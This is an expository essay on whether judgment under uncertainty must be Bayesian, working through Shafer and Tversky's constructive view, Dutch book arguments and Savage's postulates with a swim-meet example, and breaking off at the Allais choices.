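# Whether judgment under uncertainty must be Bayesian, and the constructive view of probability

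## The Bayesian norm and the view that rejects it

Bayesianism is the doctrine that a rational person's beliefs come in numerical degrees, that these degrees obey the rules of probability, and that new evidence changes them by a fixed rule. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers treat the doctrine as a norm and consider anyone whose beliefs depart from it to be irrational to that extent. In the 1980s the statistician Glenn Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that rationality does not require following it. On their "constructive" view, people build probability judgments from evidence. The Bayesian rules are one set of tools for doing this, and other tools may work better for some problems.

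*Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (Shafer and Tversky, 1985) describes a spectator at a college swim meet who is judging whether Curt Langley will win a 1650-yard freestyle race. She has followed Curt for several seasons. He has swum the first 1000 yards in 9 minutes and 25 seconds, a distance that would take him about 9 minutes and 57 seconds at the pace of his best earlier races. His only close rival is a visiting swimmer called Cowan, who is about 12 yards behind and about whom she knows only the name. Curt is a steady swimmer who seldom sets a pace he cannot keep. He may well have trained hard, because this is his last year, the championships are close, and a freshman has lately been outshining him. But she has never seen him swim this fast, and he was much slower only a few weeks ago, so he may tire or collapse.

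Suppose she puts the probability that Curt wins at 0.8. The result of the race can't show whether that number is right, since a swimmer with a 0.8 probability of winning can lose. A tally of similar races might help, but she would have to decide which races count as similar. She could count races in which Curt started fast, or races in which any leader was this far ahead with 650 yards to go, and Shafer and Tversky point out that she chooses which repetitions to imagine. She can also check the number against her other probabilities. Suppose she gives 0.8 to Curt's winning and only 0.05 to his not winning, because she has so little evidence about Cowan. A Bayesian will say she has made a mistake, since the two must sum to 1, but on the constructive view she may not have.

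### The rules of probability

A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, or how strongly the evidence supports it. A chance is a probability known as a fact about a repeatable process, such as the throw of a die. If the die is fair, the chance of a six is 1/6, which is both the frequency of sixes in a long run of throws and the rate at which bets on a six break even over that run. Both sides accept that chances obey the probability calculus, but they disagree about whether degrees of belief must. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a memoir of his work, Shafer (2016) recalls that as a student he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief.

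Probability has three basic rules. No probability is negative, and a proposition that is certain to be true has probability 1. The third rule, additivity, says that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates additivity with a die, where the chance of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 3/6. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities sum to 1, which is the rule the spectator broke.

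The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is true as well:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

For the die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Bayes's theorem follows in one step. The definition makes P(H and E) equal to P(H) × P(E|H), so for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

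P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

A bag holds two dice, an ordinary one and a trick die with a six on three of its faces. Someone draws a die without looking, throws it and gets a six. Before the throw, the probability that she had drawn the trick die was 1/2. The trick die gives a six with probability 1/2 and the ordinary one with probability 1/6, so the overall probability of a six was 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she drew the trick die is now (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 3/4.

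So far this is arithmetic. The theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at a single time, so she can accept it without accepting anything about how beliefs ought to change. To get her beliefs after the throw, she needs a further principle, the rule of conditioning, which replaces the old probability of A with P(A and B)/P(B) when she learns B. Shafer separated the rule from the theorem in his first book, and Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, remarks that many statisticians are still unfamiliar with the distinction. With dice the rule looks like common sense. It is harder to apply at the poolside, because the spectator would need one probability that Curt would be this fast at 1000 yards if he had really improved and another if he had not, and nobody has told her either.

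### Four claims in one

Economists summarise the doctrine in three tenets, listed in *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011): a decision maker should have probabilistic beliefs about any fact she does not know, should revise them by Bayes's rule, and should maximise expected utility. It is better to count four, because the first tenet combines two ideas and someone could accept one without the other.

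1. Exactness: for every proposition, a rational person has one exact number as her degree of belief.
2. Additivity: these numbers add in the way that chances do.
3. Conditioning: when she learns something, she changes the numbers by the rule of conditioning and in no other way.
4. Expected utility: when she has to choose, she multiplies the utility of each possible consequence (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total.

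The Bayesian norm in the strict sense is the second and third claims. The first claim supplies the numbers they govern, and the fourth connects belief with action.

Serious people have accepted some of the four and rejected others. R. A. Fisher and Andrei Kolmogorov, who shaped much of modern statistics and probability theory, both worked with additive probabilities, but both wrote that some events have no probability at all. A milder way to give up exactness is to describe a person's beliefs by a set of additive distributions, which gives only a lower and an upper bound for each proposition. Shafer's belief functions keep exact numbers but drop additivity. Shafer's *Comment* describes a problem for conditioning that the German mathematician Felix Hausdorff raised in 1901. A person may discover that something she took as known was wrong. If she had been certain of it, its negation had probability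 zero, and conditioning on that negation would mean dividing by zero. Her beliefs can be exact and additive before and after the discovery, but she did not get from one set of beliefs to the other by conditioning. Expected utility has met resistance even where the chances are not in question. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais constructed choices between lotteries in which many people's preferences fit no assignment of utilities.

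An argument for one claim therefore need not support the others. For example, a proof that betting rates must be additive does not establish exactness unless it also shows that everyone must have a betting rate on everything. The standard theories tend to imply the claims together. Suppes observes in *The Measurement of Belief* that formal theories of rational decision since the 1930s have almost uniformly led to a unique probability distribution.

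### Normative, descriptive, prescriptive

Whether people's judgments in fact satisfy the four claims is a separate question. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) gives a different test for each of three kinds of decision theory. A descriptive theory is good if it matches the choices people make, a normative theory if it offers an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive theory if it helps people decide better.

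Their lung cancer example shows how far the three can diverge. Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to choose between two treatments. More patients survive treatment B itself, but more of those who had treatment A are alive after five years. One group read the figures as numbers of survivors, and another read them as numbers of deaths. In the first group 37% preferred treatment B, compared with 61% in the second. A descriptive theory has to account for this gap. Most normative theories don't allow for it, since the information is identical and the wording would not sway an idealised chooser. The gap is a pressing problem for anyone advising a real patient, and showing both versions does not remove it, since people who saw both chose much as if they had seen only the deaths.

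Whether judgment must be Bayesian is a normative question. Tversky's experiments with Daniel Kahneman showed that untrained reasoning breaks the rules of probability, but they do not settle the dispute, because a Bayesian can call the violations errors. Shafer also did not offer belief functions as a better description of how people think. When Tversky asked him whether his rules were descriptive or normative, he answered that they were neither, and that he did not consider the Bayesian rules norms either.

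Tversky thought the word "prescriptive" might make room for both Bayesian theory and belief functions. Shafer's memoir reports that he discussed this at the conference with Tversky and Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, but the conversation did not go far. Raiffa took "prescriptive" to mean being realistic about how close a client can come to the Bayesian ideal, without changing the ideal itself. Shafer preferred to say that analyses with belief functions are legitimate arguments, which may or may not persuade. He had already objected to "normative" in *Constructive Probability* (1981), where he argued that calling a way of thinking an ideal is empty unless it suits people's needs and capabilities, and that presenting Bayesian theory as the behaviour of ideal agents assumes the very thing in dispute.

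### From Bernoulli to Shafer

Numerical degrees of belief are about three centuries old, and at the start they were not additive. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli opened the fourth part of *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713) by defining subjective certainty as the measure of our knowledge of a truth. He defined probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from certainty as a part differs from the whole. He wanted to carry numbers from games of chance into civil, criminal and business affairs. But Shafer's *Comment* notes that he did not think one can always find probabilities for a thing and its contrary that sum to 1. Jean d'Alembert, the leading French mathematician of the next generation, doubted the project of extending probability to such affairs. In 1767 he put physics, history, medicine, law and business among the subjects where mathematical demonstration is rare or impossible.

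In the later eighteenth century, however, Bayes, and after him Pierre-Simon Laplace, worked out how to reason backwards from observed events to the probabilities of their causes, starting from probabilities assigned beforehand. Laplace had no doubts about how widely the method applied, and his *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* covers subjects from games to mortality tables and the duration of marriages. Some writers still disagreed, including Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that some probabilities are objective and some subjective, and that some propositions may have no numerical probability of any sort.

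The modern norm took shape between the 1920s and the 1950s. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed to measure a belief by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that someone whose betting rates break the rules of probability can be made to lose whatever happens. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preference in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Rationality under uncertainty* (Zappia, 2018) recounts how economists came to equate rationality with obeying axioms of this kind. According to Giocoli, Savage wanted to rebuild traditional statistics on the new foundation and by his own admission failed, but his book succeeded in economics.

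The vocabulary of conditioning is also recent. In the eighteenth century Abraham de Moivre spoke of the probability of a second event once the first "shall have been consider'd as having happen'd", and used it to calculate the probability of both. Mathematicians began to define conditional probability as a ratio only in the middle of the twentieth century. The earliest use Shafer has found of "conditionalize" for an action performed on probabilities dates from 1957, and "update" in this sense seems to have been coined in the late 1970s. This history makes it harder to regard conditioning as something that probability has always meant, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

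Shafer came to the subject through Arthur Dempster, whose course he took at Harvard in 1971. Dempster's papers of the 1960s derived upper and lower probabilities from statistical data. Shafer saw in them a calculus for evidence of any kind, which he published in 1976 as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In 1978 he applied it to his own house in the Kansas countryside, weighing evidence from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours about which of two rooms was the original building. He did a Bayesian analysis alongside it. Critics asked what his numbers meant if they were not betting rates. He developed his reply during a year at Stanford, in talks with Tversky, and published it in 1981 as *Constructive Probability*. His joint paper with Tversky, which contains the swimming race example, followed in 1985. In 1986 Shafer published a critique of Savage's axioms, with comments by leading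 Bayesians.

### The two positions

Bayesians recognise one standard of rational belief and choice. A person's degrees of belief on any subject should be exact numbers that obey the probability calculus, she should revise them by conditioning, and she should choose what maximises her expected utility. Bell and colleagues describe a decision maker who constructs her probabilities and utilities bit by bit, checking for inconsistencies as she goes, and they call the idea that the numbers already exist in her head "a Platonic myth". People will fall short of the Bayesian standard, and a sensible adviser allows for that without adopting a second standard. John Pratt, a collaborator of Raiffa's, wrote in his 1986 comment on Shafer that procedures or feelings that conflict with expected utility are incoherent, and that to look for "other rationalities is a waste of time".

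On the constructive view, a probability judgment is an argument. The person making it compares her evidence with standard examples, mostly from games of chance, and reports which of them it most resembles. Before she does this, her beliefs are too vague to have a definite structure, Bayesian or otherwise. The Bayesian calculus is one language for making the comparison, and belief functions are another. Which one works better may vary from problem to problem, and on some problems neither may work. No language is binding on everyone for every problem. She must explain to her critics what her evidence is and how she got from it to the number, and they may challenge any step.

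## The argument from sure loss in betting

The best-known argument for additive degrees of belief starts from a ticket that pays 1 unit of money if some proposition A is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks A as likely as not would presumably value the ticket at 0.50, and the surer she is of A, the more the ticket is worth to her. So it seems natural to measure her degree of belief in A by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Suppose she values a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A at 0.60 each, and buys both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

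The spectator at the swim meet, who gave 0.8 to Curt's winning and 0.05 to his not winning, is also open to a sure loss if she will sell tickets at those prices as well as buy them. A stranger can buy both tickets from her for 0.85. She will have to pay out 1 on one of them, so she loses 0.15 however the race ends. If her prices summed to more than 1, she would lose by buying both tickets instead, so only prices that sum to 1 protect her in both cases. Ramsey mentioned this kind of loss in passing in 1926, eleven years before de Finetti's argument.

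### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalises these examples. If someone's prices break any rule of probability, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose her money. The philosopher Alan Hájek proves this one rule at a time in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone who puts a negative price on a ticket will pay another person to take it, and may then have to pay out on it as well. Someone who values a ticket at 0.90 when it is on something certain to be true will sell it at that price and then have to pay out 1.

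For additivity, take two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, with prices a and b, and let r be her price for a ticket on "A or B". If r is greater than a + b, she buys the ticket on "A or B" and sells the two single tickets. She has then paid r − (a + b) more than she received, and the tickets' payoffs never make up the loss. If A is true, she collects 1 on one ticket and pays 1 on another, and the same happens if B is true. If both are false, no ticket pays. If r is less than a + b, she makes the opposite trades and again loses the difference.

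A similar construction covers conditional probability. De Finetti used a bet on A that is called off, with the buyer's money returned, if B is false. If B is true, the bet pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Suppose someone's price is 0.50 for B, 0.50 for not-B and 0.30 for "A and B". The ratio formula gives 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, as the price of the conditional bet. If she pays 0.70 instead, she could have had the same returns from a ticket on "A and B" plus seven-tenths of a ticket on not-B, which at her own prices cost 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. An opponent who sells her the conditional bet and buys the other package from her makes 0.05 for certain. Bayesians need a further argument, with bets at two different times, to justify the rule of conditioning.

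The theorem would give people little reason to obey the rules if those who obeyed them could lose in the same way. Hájek observes that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to obey it, since those who obey it will die too. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse: if a person's prices obey the rules of probability, nobody can make a Dutch book against her with finitely many bets at those prices. When outcomes are weighted by her own probabilities, her average gain on each bet at her prices is zero, so her average gain on any finite collection of these bets is also zero. A collection that lost money in every case would have an average gain below zero, so no such collection exists.

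### Four premises

Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, but the theorem is about betting prices, and drawing a conclusion about belief from it requires four further premises.

1. A person's degrees of belief fix her betting rates: if she believes A to degree 0.60, she values a ticket on A at 0.60.
2. She must take either side of any bet at that rate, whichever side her opponent chooses.
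3. Bets that are fair singly are fair together.
4. It is irrational to be exposed to a sure loss.

### Are degrees of belief betting rates?

What someone would pay for a ticket depends on more than how strongly she believes the proposition. She may dislike gambling, or think no one will ever settle the bet. Even without such complications, a good degree of belief and a good price can differ. Suppose she has to quote a price on whether a certain very long number is prime, with no time to work it out. A degree of belief of 0.50 seems sensible. But the number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not, so at 0.50 she can lose a bet she could not have won. A price of 0 or 1 would not reflect her evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that she may do better to quote one of them and hope it is right.

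De Finetti closed the gap between belief and betting by defining a degree of belief as a betting rate. He thought that any quantity without a practical definition like this was still "verbal diarrhoea". Few philosophers would now define a mental state by a single test for it. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen (1996) imagines people who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would be wrong with her beliefs, even though she has no betting preferences that could be at fault. Christensen argues that if beliefs are partly defined by what they lead people to do, they are also partly defined by their links to other beliefs. Bayesians have to allow that those links can fail, because a norm that nobody could break would be pointless, and he sees no reason to think the link between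 belief and betting is any firmer.

Ramsey's defence of using bets is better than de Finetti's definition. He said that people bet all the time, whether or not they gamble. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and she would stay at home if she doubted it enough. On this view, betting tickets and prices are a simplified model of ordinary action. Ramsey did not rely only on psychology, since his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

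Shafer replied in 1981 that human choices fit the betting model badly. A bettor knows the value of the prize beforehand. In many important choices, he argued, people don't yet know what they value, and they largely discover or decide it by choosing. A student considering whether to become a doctor can't yet know how much she values a doctor's life, because ten years of medicine will help determine that. He also held that the immediate purpose of a probability judgment is to understand something, even if that understanding later guides action.

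The station example is also weaker than it looks. By setting out, the traveller shows that her confidence in the train is high enough to justify the walk. This sets a minimum for her degree of belief but doesn't give an exact number. A Bayesian can reply that staying at home is also a choice, so she has to choose one or the other. But staying at home differs from selling someone a bet that the train will run, because she owes nobody anything if it does.

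Shafer's remaining objection is practical. He treated as an empirical question whether people judge the strength of their evidence better by asking what odds they would accept, as they might if the thought of losing money made them concentrate. The studies he knew of did not suggest that imagining bets helped people more than imagining frequencies. He found that imagining bets drew his own attention away from the evidence and towards the money, the embarrassment of losing and the astuteness of his opponent. He thought that consulting one's willingness to bet would make sense only for someone who had already analysed the evidence thoroughly without being aware of it. The spectator has not done that. To decide what she would stake on Curt, she still has to think about his pace, his training and his earlier races.

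### One side or both

The spectator lost 0.15 because she had to sell tickets at the same prices at which she would buy them. Suppose instead that she only has to name buying prices, and she offers 0.80 for a ticket on Curt and 0.05 for a ticket on his not winning. Her two numbers break the rule that they must sum to 1, but nobody can exploit her for it. An opponent who sells her both tickets is certain to lose, because he receives 0.85 and has to pay out 1.

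Her prices are still constrained, however. If she offers 0.60 for a ticket on a proposition and 0.60 for a ticket on its negation, an opponent can sell her both and she loses 0.20. Similarly, if she offers 0.30 for each of two incompatible propositions, she has in effect offered 0.60 for a ticket that pays if either is true, since an opponent can sell her the pair. The British statistician C. A. B. Smith, in *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision* (1961), and later Peter Williams, studied one-sided betting schemes of this kind. They showed that nobody can make a Dutch book against her if and only if the highest prices to which her offers commit her in this way are lower probabilities, meaning that some set of additive distributions exists in which the smallest probability of each proposition equals that price. Her prices for the race meet this condition. Among all the distributions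 that give Curt a probability of winning between 0.80 and 0.95, the smallest probability of his winning is 0.80, and the smallest probability of his not winning is 0.05. Prices of 0.60 and 0.60 do not meet it, because no additive distribution gives both a proposition and its negation at least 0.60.

The rule that the argument supports therefore depends on the betting scheme it assumes. Nau, in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, generalises both de Finetti's and Smith's results with the same theorem of linear algebra. The two schemes differ in whether the opponent may choose which side of each bet to take, and the mathematics does not determine which scheme a rational person has to enter. Smith kept Bayesian methods under the looser scheme, using Bayes's theorem for inference and expected utility for decisions, and gave up only the idea that personal probabilities have precise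 values.

In the one-sided scheme, a person can stay safe by offering nothing for any ticket, and we would then learn nothing about her beliefs. The two-sided scheme makes her trade in both directions, which gives her a reason to name a price that reflects what she thinks. It is therefore a useful way to elicit a probability from someone who has one, but it doesn't show that everyone has one.

There can also be a good reason to refuse the other side. Shafer notes that people are comfortable with fair bets in games of chance because they know the chances and know that no opponent understands the game better. The spectator has neither assurance, because she knows only Cowan's name, and a stranger who is keen to buy a ticket against Curt for 0.05 may have watched Cowan train. Defenders of the argument usually stipulate that the opponent has no such advantage. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*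 (Rabinowicz 2014) describes the imagined opponent as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent herself. But the spectator would have to know that about the stranger before she could safely sell to him.

None of this singles out Shafer's own theory. He concedes that no betting scheme seems to exist in which avoiding a Dutch book yields exactly the belief functions. Every belief function has the mathematical form of a lower probability, so a person can use one to set buying prices without risking a sure loss, but additive probabilities or some other lower probability would work too. He takes this to show that avoiding a sure loss is a minor part of what a degree of belief means.

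### Adding bets together

To make a Dutch book, an opponent combines several bets that a person finds acceptable individually, but that person may still reject them as a collection. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of someone who has two dollars and needs to get home. The bus costs one dollar, but he would rather take a cab, which costs six. He will risk a dollar to win six if a die shows a six, and he would accept the same bet on a five. He won't take both bets, because if he loses both dollars he will have to walk.

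The usual answer is that the stakes should be in utility rather than dollars, because on the second bet the man stands to lose his ride home, which he values at far more than a dollar. Hájek objects that the standard way of defining utility, which goes back to Ramsey, relies on a theorem that derives utilities and additive probabilities together from a person's preferences. Anyone who accepts that theorem's assumptions already has an argument for additivity and doesn't need the one from betting.

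Armendt has a different reply, which needs only a rough notion of value. Suppose the man says that two losses together are worse for him than the sum of two separate losses. Then he should also say that losing one bet at double the stake is more than twice as bad, so his betting rate on a single proposition changes with the stake. But Bayesians assumed from the start that what he believes does not depend on the stake. Armendt concludes that the objector is rejecting the Bayesian idea of a degree of belief altogether, rather than finding a fallacy in the argument. That conclusion seems right for the man with the bus fare.

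The premise is harder to defend for infinite collections of bets, which Bayesians need to extend additivity to infinitely many propositions. Hájek repeats a story from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she decides about the others, she is better off eating any given piece, yet eating them all gets her expelled. De Finetti and Savage both declined to require additivity for infinitely many propositions.

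Even with finitely many bets, much depends on how a person values a series of them. Pruss (2019) argued on his blog that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief can escape Dutch books if she calculates expected utility by a different formula. A month later he counted five procedures for deciding on a series of bets, which agree when the probabilities are consistent but can disagree when they are not. They differ, for example, on whether she values each new bet alone or together with the bets she has already accepted. A spectator who values them together will sell the stranger a ticket on Curt for 0.80 but refuse to sell him the other one for 0.05, because she notices that the second sale would make her loss certain. Armendt considers such refusals irrelevant because the argument is about the beliefs she holds at one moment, so it doesn't matter if she changes her prices halfway through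 the sale.

### What is wrong with a sure loss?

Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their degrees of belief, and those who do can decline to bet. Hájek compares the threat to the danger of a painful death in Venice, which you can avoid by never going there but which is hardly a reason to stay away. The person with prices of 0.60 and 0.60 might even profit from them. If a careless customer buys both tickets from her for 1.20, she pays out 1 and keeps 0.20. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why it isn't an equally good argument for breaking the rules. His answer is that people accept bets on better terms than their own price as well as bets at that price. Someone whose prices are 0.50 and 0.50 would also sell both tickets to that customer at 0.60 each, so she can make the same sure gain without risking a sure loss.

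A sure loss would be a practical misfortune, but the argument is meant to show a fault in belief. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people for breaking the rules of probability. That would give everyone an excellent reason to obey, but it would not show that offenders had misjudged their evidence.

Many defenders agree and say that the argument was never about losing money. Ramsey wrote that if a person broke the rules, his choices would depend on how the options were presented to him, which he called absurd. Brian Skyrms developed this remark into a reading of the whole argument, and Armendt follows him. A pair of tickets, one on A and one on an incompatible proposition B, pays the same in every case as a single ticket on "A or B", so the pair and the single ticket are the same bet described in two ways. Someone with non-additive prices gives that bet two different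 values, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". The bookie only illustrates this fault, which she would have even if he did not exist or she refused to bet with him.

This is the best version of the argument, and it answers most of the objections about bookies. But it depends entirely on the premise about adding bets together. The spectator would give 1 for both tickets on the race, since one of them must win. She would also give 1 for a single ticket that pays whether or not Curt wins, so she values the same thing consistently. She offers 0.80 and 0.05 only when she considers each ticket by itself, and one ticket by itself is not the same thing as the pair.

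Armendt noticed this gap but closed only part of it. His reply about stakes deals with people who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of the two. The spectator values the pair at more than the sum, and Armendt grants that nothing else the argument assumes rules this out. He thought plausible cases were hard to find, though he mentions someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together give the same coverage. The constructive view supplies a whole class of cases. A person with little evidence for either a proposition or its negation may offer little for a ticket on each, and still know that the two tickets together are worth exactly 1. A Bayesian may think her prices are too cautious, but to show that they are inconsistent he has to assume that the values of the separate tickets must sum to the value of the pair. For a proposition and its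 negation, that assumption is the rule he set out to prove.

Christensen tries to free the argument from preferences. On his account, a degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, other things being equal, whether or not the person wants to make it. If a single set of beliefs sanctions each of several bets, and together they guarantee a loss, then something is wrong with the beliefs. He does not present this as a conclusive proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that fairness still depends on what bets are worth to someone, and that two bets can each be fair without being fair together. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every unit of it equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone else. The encyclopedia replies that if a simple agent has a defect, it lies in her beliefs combined with her preferences,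 and the same beliefs might be harmless in someone who wants other things. On the constructive view, a difficulty arises earlier, in the step from a degree of belief to a fair bet. When the spectator says 0.05, she means that she has very little evidence that Curt will lose, and it is far from obvious that this sanctions selling a ticket against him for 0.05.

### A norm for people who quote prices

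The argument does show that a bookmaker or market trader should keep her prices additive if she quotes one price for each ticket and has to buy or sell at that price as customers choose. Shafer accepted this, calling Bayesian theory "clearly a norm for behavior within a particular betting scheme", but denied that this made it a useful norm for ordinary thought and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia is a little more generous. It concludes that if we idealise the connection between a person's degrees of belief and how she values her options, the argument shows that incoherence is a defect in her evaluations. But it finds little to suggest that rationality requires that connection.

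Philosophers have not given up additivity as a result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, describes the thesis that rational degrees of belief obey the probability rules as not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy, and presents the arguments for it partly because they are instructive. Armendt suspected in 1993 that acceptance of the Dutch book argument was declining even though Bayesianism was not. He thought Bayesians might have come to rely instead on deriving probabilities from rational preferences.

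## Savage's argument from rational preferences

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the standard derivation of probabilities from preferences. Savage began with a person's preferences among the things she might do, without assuming probabilities or betting prices. He laid down seven postulates that he thought a rational person would want her preferences to satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she had an exact, additive probability for every event and maximised expected utility. If the postulates are requirements of rationality, the Bayesian seems to have an argument for additivity that does not require a bookmaker.

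### States, consequences and acts

Savage illustrated his framework with an omelet. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* discusses a version in which John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and John has to finish making the omelet. He doesn't know whether a sixth egg, lying on the table, is good or rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it first.

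| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |

Each column of the table is a state, a way the world might be in the respects that matter to the decision. Each entry is a consequence. Each row is an act, a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. An event is any set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow.

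Savage's acts include many that nobody could perform. The table has six different consequences, so with two states there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible rows, and John can carry out only three. One of the other 33 gives him a six-egg omelet whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. An act that has the same consequence in every state is called a constant act. Savage's proof requires John to have preferences among all 36 acts.

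### The seven postulates

The first postulate is that the person can rank all the acts in a single order, with ties allowed. For any two acts she must either prefer one or be indifferent between them, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h. A familiar defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers f to g, g to h and h to f might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the act she started with. This argument doesn't support the requirement that she rank every pair, because a person can have no opinion about two acts without having cyclic preferences.

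The second postulate is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. *The Sure Thing Principle* starts with the same example. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy without knowing who will win.

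The postulate itself is a little more general. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, a person's preference between them must depend only on their consequences if the event does happen. For example, suppose two jobs pay the same bonus if the firm is sold and different salaries if it isn't. Someone who prefers the first job must still prefer it when both bonuses are doubled or both are cancelled.

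The third postulate says that a better consequence is better in every state. If John prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg one, he must prefer it on the supposition that it rains and on the supposition that it doesn't. (Savage makes an exception for events that the person treats as impossible.)

The fourth postulate concerns the comparison of probabilities, which Savage defined in terms of choice. A person considers A more probable than B if she would rather receive a prize when A occurs than the same prize when B occurs. The postulate requires that her choice not depend on the prize, because otherwise the definition would be useless. A spectator who would rather receive a hundred dollars if Curt wins than if a coin lands heads must make the same choice when the prize is a holiday.

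The other three are more technical. One is that the person prefers at least one consequence to another. Another is that she can always divide the world into events so improbable that changing what an act yields in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. The last extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

### From preferences to numbers

Additivity comes from the sure-thing principle. Suppose event C can't happen together with A or with B. A ticket that pays a prize if "A or C" happens and one that pays it if "B or C" happens give the same result when C happens. By the sure-thing principle, that shared result makes no difference to which ticket she prefers, so she must prefer the ticket on "A or C" to the one on "B or C" exactly when she prefers a ticket on A to a ticket on B. In other words, A is more probable than B if and only if "A or C" is more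 probable than "B or C".

This orders events but does not yet assign them numbers. As Gaifman and Liu recount, de Finetti had hoped that such an ordering would be enough, but in 1959 mathematicians found one, on a set of five basic possibilities, that no probability distribution can reproduce. Savage needed the postulate about small events to guarantee that a probability distribution matches the ordering. For example, ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 sequences, which the spectator considers equally probable. Suppose she would rather have a prize depend on Curt's winning than on any 819 of the sequences, but would rather have it depend on 820 of them than on Curt's winning. Her probability that Curt wins then lies between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024, or about 0.8. More tosses would narrow this range as far as anyone likes.

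Once she has probabilities, gambles can be used to measure utilities. If she is indifferent between a five-egg omelet and a gamble with a 0.7 probability of the best consequence and a 0.3 probability of the worst, the five-egg omelet lies seven-tenths of the way up her scale. Savage's representation theorem then says that there is exactly one probability distribution P, and one utility function u (apart from the choice of its zero and its unit), such that she prefers whichever act has the higher value of

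P(E₁) × u(c₁) + P(E₂) × u(c₂) + … + P(Eₙ) × u(cₙ),

where the act yields the consequence c₁ if the event E₁ happens, c₂ if E₂ happens, and so on.

The uniqueness depends on the enormous number of imaginary acts. We learn far less from John's real choice. Suppose we give a clean six-egg omelet a utility of 10, the same omelet with a saucer to wash 9, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash 7, and no omelet 0. If p is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl is worth 10p and using the saucer is worth 9p + 7(1 − p), so he should use the bowl if p is above 7/8. If he does, we learn that p is at least 7/8, provided we guessed his utilities correctly. Someone who minded washing up more would choose the bowl at a lower probability.

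The theorem also doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagines a woman called Alice who bets consistently at roulette but, because she feels lucky, gives the numbers probabilities quite different from their long-run frequencies. If her betting satisfies the postulates, her probabilities are as acceptable by Savage's standard as anyone else's. The theorem shows that a person whose preferences satisfy the postulates can be represented in this way. It doesn't show that anyone ought to satisfy them, and critics attacked the sure-thing principle before Savage's book was published.

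### The Allais choices

In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a symposium in Paris. Maurice Allais, who was there to criticise it, put some hypothetical choices to him over lunch. Savage later discussed these choices in his book, presenting them as lotteries whose prizes depend on which of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
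| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

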